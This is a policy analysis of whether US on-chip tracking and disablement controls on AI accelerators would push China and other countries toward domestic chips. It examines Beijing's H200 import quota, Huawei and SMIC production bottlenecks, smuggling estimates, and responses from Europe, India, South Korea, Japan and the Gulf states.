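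The rationing is weaker evidence about what Beijing would have done if the United States had never restricted chips. By then, Chinese officials had watched Washington ban the H20, license it again, and reverse its policy on the H200, which probably explains some of their caution in 2026. The rationing shows that pressure towards self-sufficiency persists when a ban is lifted, as Rhodium Group predicted in 2025.

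### Fear of hidden controls as an explanation

Beijing may have held up the H200 for security reasons as well as to protect Chinese chipmakers. It had complained about alleged backdoors in the H20 a year earlier, and The Straits Times reports that officials again cited a cybersecurity risk, along with concern that an influx of American processors would hinder the domestic industry. The chips' detour through the United States for testing could also lead officials to suspect that they had been tampered with there.

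A small quota fits both motives, because it protects Chinese sellers and limits how many chips Washington could disable. The preference for Chinese chips in inference also fits both. If the United States disabled a company's training chips, its next model would be late, but disabling its inference chips would stop services that people use every day. A government that feared a shutdown would therefore also keep foreign chips out of inference.

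The Chip Security Act advanced through Congress between March and July 2026. In July, Beijing told companies that they could buy H200s, and a month later it let in the first large batches. If fear of tracking had driven the quota, Beijing should have become stricter as the bill advanced. The shortage of computing power may have outweighed a growing fear, but these decisions show no sign that the fear grew.

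If Beijing had expected a tracking mandate, it would also have had a reason to import H200s quickly, because chips that arrived before the mandate would probably escape most of its requirements. Instead, if the reported figure is roughly right, it left hundreds of thousands of them across the border in Hong Kong. This is decent evidence that a future mandate was not Beijing's main concern, but it doesn't rule out a fear that the chips already contained some form of control.

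Beijing's treatment of chips outside the mainland also fits protectionism better than fear of a US shutdown. James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, reported that most of each company's US-licensed allowance, thought to be up to 100,000 chips, had to stay outside mainland China. Washington could track or disable a chip in a foreign data centre at least as easily as one in Shanghai, so keeping chips abroad does little to prevent a shutdown. It does stop them from competing with domestic chips for space in mainland data centres. It would also keep them off sensitive Chinese networks, so fear of spying could explain part of the policy.

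Officials' public statements barely mention hidden controls in this period. In The Straits Times' report on the July quota, a Chinese embassy spokesman opposed the "weaponisation" of technological issues in general terms. In November the foreign ministry objected to Washington "overstretching" the idea of national security, according to Global Times' *China opposes US overstretching national security concept, unjustified suppression of Chinese institutions* (2026). Both statements criticised American policy while Beijing itself was keeping American chips out, so they are weak evidence of Beijing's motives. But officials who wanted to blame a backdoor could have done so, as the internet regulator did in 2025.

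Buyers said little in public, so their opinion of the chips has to be inferred from what they did. By the end of October, a seller in mainland China was offering an eight-chip H200 server for more than 6 million yuan (roughly $900,000), about three times the price a year earlier. AsiaOne's source for this figure also said servers with banned Blackwell chips cost more than 20 million yuan. Customers who seriously expected Washington to switch off their chips would probably not pay that much. The higher price could also reflect rising worldwide demand for AI chips, but that too suggests Chinese buyers had not lost interest.

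Orders for weaker American chips support the same conclusion. BNN Bloomberg's *ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent place over US$35 billion worth of Nvidia chip orders* (2026) reported in October that the three companies had ordered more than 3 million RTX PRO 5500 graphics cards, which comply with US export rules. In September 2025, China's internet regulator had told Chinese companies to cancel orders for a similar Nvidia card.

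That order probably exaggerates demand. Stan (2026), in *Nvidia blames “outdated” curbs as China orders $35bn of RTX PRO 5500s*, writes that Nvidia might fill only 5 to 10 per cent of it, or about 150,000 to 300,000 cards. Customers who expect to receive only a small part of their order have a reason to order more than they need. Even so, 150,000 cards would cost well over $1 billion, which is a lot for customers to spend if they distrust the supplier.

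Even an institution with more to fear seems to have wanted the H200. Northwestern Polytechnical University, which is known for defence research, reportedly bought several of the chips despite US controls. The foreign ministry made its November statement in response to a question about these reports, and the spokeswoman said she was not aware of the case. A few chips in a university laboratory prove very little about the Chinese military's opinion of Nvidia, but they don't suggest alarm.

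Fear of hidden controls may therefore have made Beijing somewhat more cautious, especially about government networks, but protecting Chinese chipmakers explains more of what it did. Reports most often give the reason as "dependence on US technology", which covers both fear of a cut-off and a wish to sell more Chinese chips. Fear of a cut-off need not involve anything inside the chip, since Washington could block sales.

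### How an import quota changes the added effect

The quota weakens one of the critics' main arguments, that on-chip controls would make Chinese buyers distrust American chips and turn to domestic ones. Let *D* be the number of American chips that Chinese companies want in a year, *L* the number that Washington will license and Nvidia will ship, and *Q* the number that Beijing will admit. Lawful imports are the smallest of the three:

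imports = min(*D*, *L*, *Q*).

If *Q* is the smallest, the quota limits imports, and only a very large change in *D* can affect them. The invented figures below are loosely based on the H200 in the autumn of 2026.

| Case | Buyers want (*D*) | Washington allows (*L*) | Beijing allows (*Q*) | Imports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No on-chip control | 1,000,000 | 900,000 | 200,000 | 200,000 |
| A control puts off 30 per cent of demand | 700,000 | 900,000 | 200,000 | 200,000 |
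| A control leads officials to cut the quota by a quarter | 1,000,000 | 900,000 | 150,000 | 150,000 |
| Washington licenses more chips because they carry a control | 1,000,000 | 1,500,000 | 200,000 | 200,000 |
| Washington bans the chip | 1,000,000 | 0 | 200,000 | 0 |

In the second row, distrust cuts demand by 300,000 chips, but imports stay the same because other companies take the permits that the worried ones no longer want. Demand would have to fall by more than 80 per cent before imports fell. Without a quota, the same distrust would have cut imports from 900,000 to 700,000.

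The fourth row is equally a problem for supporters who expect on-chip controls to bring wider American sales. If Beijing is already refusing chips that Washington has licensed, a more generous American licence won't increase sales there. In China's case, a binding quota therefore weakens the supporters' argument as well as the critics' warning about buyers.

In the remaining row, the third, officials respond to the control themselves. They could do this easily because permits rest on unpublished, case-by-case decisions, so they would not have to amend a law or explain themselves. They have already used proposed American controls as an argument against the H20.

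A smaller quota would raise China's self-sufficiency percentage in any case, but it would speed up domestic production only if Chinese factories could make more chips.

Officials' willingness to cut the quota would depend on how short of chips China was. During a severe shortage, like the one in the summer of 2026, refusing American chips would delay China's best AI models, and a location check would be a weak reason to accept that delay. Once Chinese chipmakers could supply the chips for most AI training, Beijing would probably shrink the quota with or without an American control. A control is most likely to matter between those two situations, when officials are divided and a modest argument could change the decision. It would then bring forward a cut that was coming anyway, perhaps by months.

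Some chips reach China outside the quota, and on-chip controls could affect those more directly. AsiaOne's account of the stockpile mentions small quantities of H200s that arrived through intermediaries and indirect routes. For any chip Washington had licensed for China, these routes evaded Beijing's limits rather than American ones. A location check would do little to stop this, because Hong Kong borders Shenzhen and the checks are accurate only to about 60 miles. But Washington has not licensed Blackwell chips for China, so a check that exposed smuggled ones could reduce the supply regardless of Beijing's quota.

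Chinese companies can also use chips that never enter the country. The quota encouraged this by leaving most of each company's licensed chips abroad. A company that trains a model in Malaysia has less need for an H200 permit or a Huawei chip. The American rule of November 2026 on overseas data centres cuts off some of that supply. If companies respond by buying more Chinese chips, it would be a mistake to attribute the increase to any tracking software in the same data centres.

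The quota did not cover every American chip equally, which may later help researchers isolate the effect of a tracking mandate. If a mandate takes effect and Beijing then cuts permits for the covered chips but still admits other American chips, the mandate will be a likely cause. Prices could reveal buyers' distrust earlier, because while the quota keeps imports below demand, distrust should lower what buyers will pay for a tracked chip before it lowers the number imported. A price gap between tracked and untracked H200s in mainland China would therefore measure that distrust even if imports did not change.

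Nvidia's H200 shipments to China have stopped, so *L* is close to zero for new H200s, as in the table's last row. While shipments are stopped, Beijing's quota doesn't limit them, and a location check can't change how many chips arrive. If Washington and Nvidia resume sales, the quota will probably limit shipments again.

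## Market shares and production limits in China

By mid-2026, Chinese companies supplied at least half of the AI accelerators sold in China, measured by number of chips. However, many of those chips contained foreign processors or memory, and shortages of parts limited how many more the companies could make. An on-chip control could lead more customers to buy Chinese chips, but it would not relieve those shortages.

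### Shipments in the first half of 2026

The market research firm IDC counted 2.008 million accelerators shipped in China in the first half of 2026, according to 劉's *2026上半年數據！輝達中國AI晶片出貨大減44% 市佔1/3強* (2026). The table combines IDC's figures from TechNode's *Nvidia’s China AI-chip share falls to 34% as Huawei reaches 28%* (2026) and 东方财富网's *华为AI芯片中国市场出货量逼近英伟达* (2026). Figures marked "about" are calculated from the rounded shares.

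| Supplier | Accelerators shipped | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 678,000 | 34% |
| Huawei | 572,000 | 28% |
| T-Head (Alibaba) | 133,000 | 7% |
| Cambricon | about 100,000 | 5% |
| Kunlunxin (Baidu) | about 80,000 | 4% |
| Hygon | about 60,000 | 3% |
| Others | about 385,000 | 19% |

The last row mixes smaller Chinese companies, such as Moore Threads, with foreign ones, such as AMD, so the Chinese share was between about 50 and 66 per cent. For all of 2025 it was 41 per cent, or 1.65 million of about 4 million chips, according to The Decoder's *Chinese chipmakers now control 41 percent of China's AI accelerator market*.

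Nvidia's shipments fell by 44 per cent from a year earlier, or roughly 530,000 chips. IDC's growth rates imply that the whole market still grew slightly, from about 1.9 million chips, so Nvidia's competitors nearly doubled their combined shipments. Huawei's shipments rose from just over 300,000. No American law required on-chip controls during this period.

凤凰网's *英伟达中国数据中心AI芯片市场份额降至34% 出货量同比降44%* (2026) notes that IDC did not list the Nvidia products it counted or say whether they included the B200 and B300, which Washington bans from sale to China. Licensed H200s can explain very few of the 678,000, since hardly any had been exported by July. The rest are presumably a mix of weaker chips that American rules allow, older stock and smuggled processors, and a tracking law would affect each differently. Huawei's rotating chairman, Xu Zhijun, said in September that Nvidia's share in China was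 hard to count, though he believed Ascend had probably overtaken it.

### Why estimates of market share differ

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, describes the steepest fall in the company's market share. He told the Associated Press that Nvidia had about 95 per cent of the market before the export bans, according to ABC News' *Nvidia's AI chip sales in China stall* (2026), and in May 2026 he said its share had fallen to zero. Huang wants Washington to loosen its rules, and "zero" makes sense only for new, officially approved sales, because IDC was still finding hundreds of thousands of Nvidia chips.

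Analysts' figures vary almost as widely. Bernstein, an investment research firm, estimated Nvidia's share at 66 per cent in 2024 and 40 per cent in 2025, and forecast 8 per cent for 2026. In June the research firm TrendForce forecast that foreign suppliers' share of China's AI server market would fall from 34 per cent to 21 per cent in 2026 (Deng, 2026, *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China's AI chip market*). By August TrendForce expected Chinese accelerators to take about 90 per cent of the domestic market, according to *China's homegrown AI accelerators to supply 90% of the country's domestic market* (Tom's Hardware), although the passage that article quotes is about high-end servers. Morgan Stanley is much more cautious and puts China's self-sufficiency in AI chips at 45 per cent for 2026.

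The firms probably disagree partly because they count different things. A share of units counts every chip equally, a share of revenue gives more weight to expensive chips, and a share of computing power gives more weight to fast ones. Suppose Huawei and Nvidia each sell 100 chips in China. Huawei's are Ascend 950DTs at an assumed $20,000 each, and Nvidia's are either B300s at $40,000 or H20s at $12,000.

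| What Nvidia sells | Huawei's share of units | Of revenue | Of computing power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 B300s | 50% | 33% | 13% |
| 100 H20s | 50% | 63% | 75% |

Computing power here means the chips' rated peak speed. IDC's figures can't show whether China gets most of its computing power from domestic chips, because nobody has published which models make up Nvidia's 678,000 chips. Li (2026) reports in *China's AI chip share tops 50%, but Nvidia still rules frontier training* that Nvidia still dominates the most demanding work, which is one reason to doubt that domestic chips supply most of the total.

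### The five steps of production

The research group Epoch AI estimates that the Ascend 950, Huawei's main AI accelerator for 2026, does about half as many calculations a second as Nvidia's H100, which first shipped in 2022. Epoch AI expects Huawei to stay three to four years behind Nvidia until at least 2030. Much of the gap comes from manufacturing, since a chip designer can only use as many transistors as the factory can print.

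Huawei relies mainly on SMIC to make its chips. SMIC's best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, about half as many as the TSMC process that Nvidia will use for its next generation. Bans on chipmaking tools make it hard for SMIC to catch up. SMIC is also slower than TSMC. Tom's Hardware cites a JP Morgan estimate that an Ascend processor takes about eight months from blank wafer to finished product, compared with about three months for similar chips at TSMC.

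SMIC also has to throw away many of the chips it prints. The usable share is called the yield, and it falls quickly as a die (a single piece of silicon) gets larger, because a larger die is more likely to contain a defect. In a simple model,

yield = e^(−*DA*),

where *D* is the number of defects per square millimetre and *A* is the area of the die. Epoch AI gives the example of a 137-square-millimetre phone chip with an assumed yield of 70 per cent. At the same defect rate, the yield would be about 18 per cent for the 665-square-millimetre dies in Huawei's older Ascend 910C and 35 per cent for the 400-square-millimetre dies in the 950. More of the small dies also fit on a wafer, so each wafer would produce about three times as many 950s as 910Cs. This is probably why Huawei accepted smaller dies. For actual yields, *How Far Behind Is China in the AI Race?* reports a rise from 20 to 40 per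 cent by early 2025 and a target of 60 per cent, which is a rough guide at best.

SMIC's wafer capacity doesn't seem to be the tightest limit, even with poor yields. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, puts SMIC's advanced capacity at 60,000 wafers a month in 2026, up from 45,000 at the end of 2025, and expects 80,000 in 2027. At a 35 per cent yield, and with a fifth of chips lost in packaging, 1.5 million Ascend 950s a year would need only about 6,000 wafers a month. SemiAnalysis itself allows for up to 20,000. But SMIC can't simply give Huawei the rest, because phone makers and other AI chip designers want the same production lines. Cambricon alone aims for 500,000 accelerators in 2026, and Tom's Hardware points out that SMIC would have to take capacity from other important customers to make them.

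The scarcest part is high-bandwidth memory. Chinese companies stockpiled about 13 million stacks of it before the American ban on memory sales took effect, and Epoch AI expects Huawei to use up its share in 2026. CXMT, China's largest memory maker, used only 5,000 wafers a month for this memory at the end of 2025. SemiAnalysis expects that to reach 30,000 wafers a month by the end of 2026 and 100,000 by the end of 2028, though it is unclear whether CXMT can expand that fast. Because of the shortage, half of the accelerators Huawei plans for 2026 use slower, more ordinary memory, which makes them less useful for work that moves a lot of data.

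Packaging joins the processor dies and memory into one device. China is relatively strong here, with several large packaging companies, and American rules leave many of the tools uncontrolled. But each failed package wastes good dies and scarce memory, and the loss grows as Huawei puts more silicon into each package.

Software affects how much work customers get out of Chinese chips, though not how many chips factories can make. Huawei's programming software, CANN, is years behind Nvidia's CUDA, and Chinese AI companies still choose Nvidia when they can. Liao Heng, the chief scientist of Huawei's chip division, says this disadvantage is disappearing as new programming tools make CUDA less important. He has an interest in saying so, but DeepSeek's release of free software components for Huawei's Ascend chips in September 2026 gives his claim some support.

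### Chinese designs with foreign parts

IDC counts Huawei's Ascend accelerators as Chinese chips wherever their parts were made. Epoch AI's median estimate is that Huawei will produce 1.5 million accelerators in 2026, and their memory comes from several places.

| Chip | Units in 2026 | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | Slower memory, probably Chinese |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | Foreign, stockpiled or smuggled |
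| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese high-bandwidth memory |
| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled high-bandwidth memory |

About a third of these chips depend on foreign memory, and only 16 per cent contain high-bandwidth memory made in China. Epoch AI acknowledges that the estimate for smuggled memory is speculative, but the total matches a press report of Huawei's plans.

Huawei's earlier Ascend chips relied even more on foreign manufacturing. According to The Decoder, SemiAnalysis estimated that Huawei got more than 2.9 million processor dies from TSMC despite the export controls. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) gives a similar number and equates the dies to about 1 million H100s. SemiAnalysis put Huawei's shipments at about 507,000 accelerators in 2024 and projected 805,000 for 2025. The Ascend 910C uses two dies and the older 910B uses one, so TSMC could have made the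 processors for nearly all of these accelerators.

Some forecasts of Huawei's 2025 output were too low. In *China's AI Chip Deficit*, written for the Council on Foreign Relations, McGuire assumed 400,000 in his main case and 800,000 in a deliberately aggressive one. IDC later counted 812,000, and foreign dies and memory probably explain much of the difference.

As stockpiles of foreign parts run out, self-sufficiency in design could fall for a while even as self-sufficiency in manufacturing rises. Huawei might ship fewer chips than it would have with foreign parts, while Chinese factories make a larger share of each chip. A researcher who looked only at shipments could mistake this for a setback.

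### Domestic computing power compared with Nvidia's

Epoch AI converts each company's output into H100-equivalents, the number of H100s with the same peak computing power. Huawei's 1.5 million chips in 2026 come to 880,000 H100-equivalents, while Nvidia's expected 5.9 million come to 23 million. Huawei would produce less than 4 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia. McGuire, who wants to keep the export controls, similarly estimated 3 to 4 per cent. Epoch AI assumes that Huawei accounts for about 80 per cent of China's domestic output, which would put the whole country at roughly 1.1 million H100-equivalents, or 5 per cent of Nvidia's total.

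With only Chinese high-bandwidth memory, Huawei's output could stay at around 1 per cent of Nvidia's through 2028, according to one estimate. Because Nvidia is also growing, Huawei would stay at that share even as its output rose to about 1 million H100-equivalents a year by 2028, several times what Chinese high-bandwidth memory could support in 2026.

These percentages don't measure self-sufficiency, because Nvidia sells most of its chips outside China. McGuire calculates that importing 3 million H200s in one year would have given China more computing power than it could make for itself until 2028 or 2029. A high domestic share in 2026 therefore partly reflects how few good foreign chips China was getting.

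### Extra demand when parts are short

Every accelerator needs a processor, memory and packaging, so the scarcest of these limits output. If Chinese companies can get processors for 2 million accelerators, memory for 1.5 million and packaging for 1.8 million, they can finish 1.5 million. Orders for another 100,000 would add to the backlog without raising output.

Chinese chipmakers appear unable to make enough AI chips to meet demand. ABC News quotes Rui Ma, founder of the research firm Tech Buzz China, saying that demand for AI chips in China still exceeds supply. In May, managers of Biren, a smaller chip designer, said that cloud companies were keen to test new Chinese processors because they could not get enough computing power. Such companies would already buy more Chinese chips if they could, even without American controls.

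The limit is somewhat flexible. Huawei got around its memory shortage by redesigning a chip, and SMIC could switch some production from phone chips to accelerators if the price were high enough. But if Huawei outbids Cambricon for CXMT's memory, China as a whole gains nothing. Even with spare capacity, production takes eight months, so orders placed in January yield few extra chips before September.

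Nvidia's competitors nearly doubled their shipments in the year to June 2026, but this doesn't necessarily show that Chinese supply can respond quickly. Production takes eight months, so any SMIC-made chips in those shipments started as wafers between roughly May and October 2025. The companies had planned that output well before then, and some of it depended on foreign parts that they can't easily replace.

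Extra demand could raise Chinese production more over several years than in the short term. Higher prices would give Chinese chipmakers more money for new production lines and a better chance of borrowing the rest. Reliable orders would also make it safer for CXMT to commit factory space to AI memory.

New users would also help improve the software, and Epoch AI thinks this could eventually make CANN competitive. This has already begun, partly because the Chinese government wants it to. In September, China's industry ministry published a plan that calls for clusters of 100,000 or more chips and more work to adapt domestic processors.

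Chinese factories could respond to extra demand more easily once a control was in force than they can now, which makes full factories a weaker reason to dismiss the critics' argument. The Chip Security Act's basic requirement might not apply until late 2027. Morgan Stanley expects 2027 to be the turning point for Chinese supply, with 4.8 million domestic AI chips shipped and self-sufficiency at 68 per cent. Epoch AI expects the memory shortage to ease considerably by 2028, although Huawei's chips will still be slow.

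### A hypothetical loss of 10 per cent of Nvidia's shipments

If on-chip controls had driven away 10 per cent of Nvidia's Chinese business in the first half of 2026, Nvidia would have shipped about 68,000 fewer chips, equal to 12 per cent of Huawei's shipments in the same period. The 10 per cent figure is hypothetical, because no survey or market study shows how many buyers would leave. Nvidia's shipments actually fell by roughly 530,000, almost eight times as many.

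The effect on self-sufficiency depends on whether Chinese companies could replace the lost chips. For simplicity, the table assumes that half of the 2.008 million accelerators were Chinese.

| Outcome | Total chips | Chinese chips | Chinese share |
|---|---|---|---|
| No loss | 2.008 million | 1.004 million | 50.0% |
| Nobody replaces the lost chips | 1.940 million | 1.004 million | 51.8% |
| Chinese companies replace all of them | 2.008 million | 1.072 million | 53.4% |

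More than half of the possible rise in China's self-sufficiency percentage would happen without any extra Chinese production. Even with full replacement, the gain of 3.4 points is small compared with the rises of 10 points in 2026 and 23 in 2027 that Morgan Stanley already expects. At those rates, with the control, China would reach the same level of self-sufficiency about four months sooner in 2026 or two months sooner in 2027.

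One-for-one replacement may also be the wrong test. Huawei's 2026 output averages about 0.59 H100-equivalents per chip, so customers would need about 115,000 Ascends to replace the 68,000 lost Nvidia chips if those were as fast as H100s, or about 20,000 if they were H20s. The example also assumes that demand determines imports. A binding Chinese import quota would reduce or eliminate the loss.

The effect is proportional to the share of customers Nvidia loses, so a control that drove away half of them would have five times the effect of one that drove away a tenth. Remote disablement might conceivably drive away half, but a location check seems unlikely to, given how eagerly Chinese companies kept buying Nvidia chips after a year of official warnings about backdoors.

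### Smuggled chips and scarcity

A location check could have a larger effect by making smuggling harder. Tavenner cites an estimate that more than 450,000 advanced chips were smuggled into China in 2024 and 2025, about a third of the number of accelerators Huawei shipped in those years. Most of the smuggled chips were faster than Huawei's, so the comparison understates their importance.

Estimates of how many chips are smuggled into China are uncertain because researchers have to infer them from the cases that come to light. CNAS (2025) estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips were smuggled in 2024, with a median of about 140,000. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) put the total through 2025 at between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents, a measure of computing power. Its median of 660,000 would be about a third of all the AI computing power in China, and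 three-quarters of what Huawei is expected to produce in 2026.

The lower end of that range is fairly well supported, since indictments and news investigations alone account for nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents. In one case, the Justice Department says that a Texas businessman and others exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s in about eight months. Trade records also support the estimate. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* notes that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia over 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. C4ADS (2026), a research group that investigates illicit trade, found 50 shipments through Vietnam, India and Malaysia worth about $13.4 million, but it counted only chips that the documents named.

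Tavenner's interview with Jacob Feldgoise describes more than 10 million simulated scenarios, in which physical inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than timing checks did. That makes timing checks a good way to find smuggled chips, but it doesn't show how many smugglers would give up. The table therefore uses three invented rates for the share of this trade that tracking would stop. It assumes that without tracking, 225,000 chips would arrive each year (half the two-year estimate), each as fast as an H100.

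| Share of smuggling stopped | Chips lost per year | Ascends needed to replace them | As a share of Huawei's 2026 output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 56,000 | 96,000 | 6% |
| 50% | 113,000 | 192,000 | 13% |
| 100% | 225,000 | 383,000 | 26% |

Tracking that stopped all smuggling would thus create demand equal to about a quarter of Huawei's yearly output, and more if the smuggled chips were newer than the H100. Distrust of location checks, which critics usually warn about, would probably create less demand for Chinese chips among lawful buyers, many of whom seem to be buying weaker chips anyway.

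Those customers would face the same shortage as everyone else, so few of them could get Chinese chips in the first year or so. But removing 225,000 foreign chips from the 2025 market would have raised the Chinese share by about two percentage points, even with no change in Chinese production.

Tracking accelerators would also not stop memory smuggling, and Huawei needs smuggled memory to make more chips. Epoch AI estimates that smuggled memory could go into about 80,000 of Huawei's accelerators in 2026, and that smuggling in 2025 freed enough stockpiled memory for another 150,000. If Washington stopped the smuggling of Nvidia chips but not of memory, it would increase demand for Huawei's Ascend chips while leaving Huawei one of its main ways to meet that demand. Stopping memory smuggling as well would hold back Chinese output, at least until CXMT could supply enough memory.

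## Evidence from countries other than China

Most countries outside China can buy Nvidia's best accelerators, though some need a US licence. An on-chip control could affect these countries more than China, because most of the chips they install in future would carry it. A government that disliked the control could accept it to keep access to American chips, buy from Huawei or another foreign supplier, or fund a domestic replacement. Only the last option would make its country more self-sufficient. So far most governments have kept buying American chips, and they fund domestic chip programmes mostly for reasons that predate concerns about tracking.

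### Europe's fear of a kill switch

In June 2026 Henna Virkkunen, the European Commission's vice-president for technology, said that one aim of its new technology laws was to ensure that "nobody has a kill switch" over Europe's critical systems. The European debate is mainly about cloud and AI services, though her phrase could also describe a chip that Washington can disable remotely. Chavez (2026), in *The Kill Switch and the Long Arm*, points out that Virkkunen was combining two American powers. Washington can order a company to stop serving a foreign customer or to hand over data it holds abroad. Neither power requires a special function in a chip. Lawfare reports that the Commission named the same two risks in its memorandum, and that three American companies control more than 70 per cent of Europe's cloud market.

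Europeans have recent examples of such cut-offs. Karim Khan, the prosecutor of the International Criminal Court, reportedly lost access to his Microsoft email after the United States sanctioned him. In June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered the AI company Anthropic to suspend access to its two most capable models for foreigners, including those at allied institutions. Anthropic could comply only by switching the models off for everyone, and the government later reversed the order.

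The allies' first response was to ask for access. According to Chavez, some G7 leaders discussed a channel that would restore trusted partners' access to the models, and EU officials later made a similar request. A real shut-off is much more serious than a location check, so this suggests that European governments would tolerate a check. But nobody can build a rival AI model in a few weeks, so the allies' longer-term response may differ. PYMNTS reports that some European lawmakers and industry groups wanted a tougher cloud law after a US shutdown. A Maltese member of the European Parliament complained of "foreign technology that foreign governments can access, manipulate, or simply switch off".

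The EU's proposed cloud law shows how little this concern extends to chips. *The EU Cloud and AI Development Act in Depth* (Inside Global Tech, 2026) describes four levels of assurance for cloud companies that serve public bodies. Even the lowest requires them to keep infrastructure and customer data in the EU. The third requires European ownership, with an exception for companies from some foreign countries that cannot force a provider to disrupt its service. The fourth allows no exception and also requires control over all the software.

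None of the requirements listed in the article concerns who made the processors. European hardware counts only as one part of a score for "Union added value", which could be worth at most 15 of the 120 points in a public tender. A European-owned cloud running on Nvidia chips could apparently reach the top level. This suggests that the Commission is less worried about controls in chips than about cloud cut-offs. The omission would matter if chips could be disabled remotely, because Washington could then stop a cloud service that met every ownership rule. Location verification alone would not give Washington that power.

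Distrust of American technology companies has done little to change what Europeans buy. European companies' share of their home cloud market fell from about 29 per cent in 2017 to around 15 per cent in 2022, despite Snowden's disclosures and the CLOUD Act of 2018, which covers data held abroad. The figures predate the recent cut-offs, but they suggest that most customers will accept a political risk to get a better product.

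### The European Chips Act

The EU has a large chip programme. The European Commission proposed its first Chips Act in February 2022, eight months before the main US bans, and investors and governments have since committed more than €52 billion to factories. The Commission's *Chips Act 2.0* (2026), a proposal to replace that law, says the EU depends almost entirely on the United States and Asia for the most advanced chips, including AI chips.

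The Commission's stated motives are shortages, foreign coercion and the loss of industry. It gives one company as an example, the Dutch chipmaker Nexperia, which has a Chinese owner. In October 2025 the Dutch government took control of Nexperia, China blocked exports of the company's chips, and European carmakers ran short. The Commission also worries about American suppliers, but it mentions neither location tracking nor remote disablement in its statement of reasons and objectives.

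The dates also make tracking an unlikely cause. The Commission set a goal of autonomy in designing and making AI chips in a plan dated 9 April 2025, a month before Senator Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act.

Even a strong European reaction would take years to produce accelerators. The Commission wants to build the EU's first plant that combines leading-edge manufacturing with advanced packaging, but says only that pilot production "could be envisaged" between 2030 and 2033. Its evaluation of the first Chips Act found that "sovereignty has not yet materially improved", partly because companies had dropped or delayed major projects. Europe is short of private investment and of customers willing to commit to European chips. A new American control might bring in some public customers, but would do much less to increase private investment.

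The Commission plans to assess the cybersecurity of chips that public bodies buy for certain critical sectors, a provision that could eventually turn concern about on-chip controls into purchasing decisions. The assessment would cover "non-technical factors" as well as technical flaws, and a supplier's legal duty to disable chips on the US government's orders would be an obvious one to consider. If the assessment led buyers to avoid American accelerators, that would be much better evidence for the critics than anything in the current proposals.

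### India, South Korea and Japan

The large Asian programmes outside China also began for other reasons. India approved its main chip subsidies in December 2021, and Japanese companies founded Rapidus, the country's leading-edge chipmaker, in August 2022. Both came before the October 2022 bans and long before Congress considered tracking AI chips.

| Country | Main public support | Domestic accelerators | Continued reliance on others |
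|---|---|---|---|
| India | 760 billion rupees for chipmaking, approved in 2021 | Government plans for an Indian processor | Public AI computing relies largely on foreign chips |
| South Korea | 150 trillion won fund for strategic industries | Rebellions and FuriosaAI sell accelerators | Nvidia agreed in 2025 to supply more than 260,000 processors |
| Japan | More than 10 trillion yen for chips and AI by fiscal 2030 | Preferred Networks designs its own | Rapidus uses technology from IBM |

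India has the clearest reason to fear both quotas and software cut-offs. The January 2025 rule on worldwide chip sales would have capped its imports, and soon afterwards its technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, said India could have its own AI processor within three to five years. In July 2025 Microsoft suspended services to Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner part-owned by Russia's Rosneft, because of EU sanctions, and restored them after Nayara went to court. Neither case involved an on-chip control. India would still need a foreign factory to make a competitive accelerator, since the large plant Tata is building in Gujarat is designed for 28-nanometre and older processes.

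South Korea is the best placed of the three to replace Nvidia. Rebellions designs accelerators that Samsung manufactures, and the country has its own supply of high-bandwidth memory. If an on-chip control drove buyers away from American chips, South Korean companies could probably respond sooner than European ones. But the government and the country's largest companies are buying Nvidia processors in bulk while supporting local designers. That is a sensible way to get a second supplier, even for buyers who have little distrust of Nvidia.

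### Security terms for Gulf buyers

The Gulf states provide the best evidence of buyers accepting controls in return for chips. They have needed US licences for advanced accelerators since 2023, according to Advisor Perspectives (2025). In May 2025 Washington announced deals worth billions of dollars, but in July it had still not approved the shipments. In November it authorised sales to G42, a state-backed company in Abu Dhabi, and Humain, its Saudi counterpart (Lee, 2026, *Xi Came to Cairo. The Big Tech Deal Went to Washington*).

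The United Arab Emirates agreed to security standards, audits and joint oversight. In return, Chavez writes, the Trump administration promised continued access to American chips as long as the Emirates kept to the terms, and in 2026 officials called that promise "ironclad". These terms are in some ways more intrusive than a location check, since auditors can learn much more about a data centre than where it is. The Emirates accepted them, probably because the alternative was to wait longer for chips or get none.

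In terms of the flow-and-stock model, the Emirates accepted oversight in return for a lower risk of a ban (*q*). The agreement is weaker evidence about remote disablement, because audits do not let Washington switch off chips that are already running. Washington's promise is also not a law, so a later administration could withdraw it.

Neither Gulf state is close to building a replacement. Saudi Arabia launched a National Semiconductor Hub in 2024, mainly to attract chip-design companies. For the next several years, a Gulf government that rejected American terms would have to buy chips from another supplier, most likely Huawei.

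### Huawei's attempts to export Ascend chips

Huawei has been trying to sell Ascend accelerators abroad since at least 2025. Nobody had confirmed a completed export as of August 2026, according to *Huawei bid to build Egypt's AI data centres, US counters* (Stan, 2026).

| Date | Buyer | Reported offer | Known result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | United Arab Emirates | A few thousand chips at most | No interest from those approached |
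| 2025 | Saudi Arabia | A few thousand chips at most | Some interest, but no confirmed sale |
| 2025 | Malaysia | About 3,000 chips | No confirmed sale |
| August 2026 | Egypt | 2,008 chips | Egypt later announced an Nvidia-based data centre |
| September 2026 | Malaysia | Unknown number for a $494 million project | Nothing signed by 8 September |
| November 2026 | Overseas cloud customers | Rented Ascend 950 computing | On sale from 30 November |

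Huawei's 2025 approaches to Gulf buyers failed even though those buyers had faced American licensing for two years, a heavier burden than a location check. Firstpost's *Huawei eyes AI chip foothold in foreign markets* says the Saudi data and AI authority was more receptive than the Emirati organisations. Huawei also had little to offer. According to Stan, it was making too few of its better 910Cs, so it offered only its second-best model.

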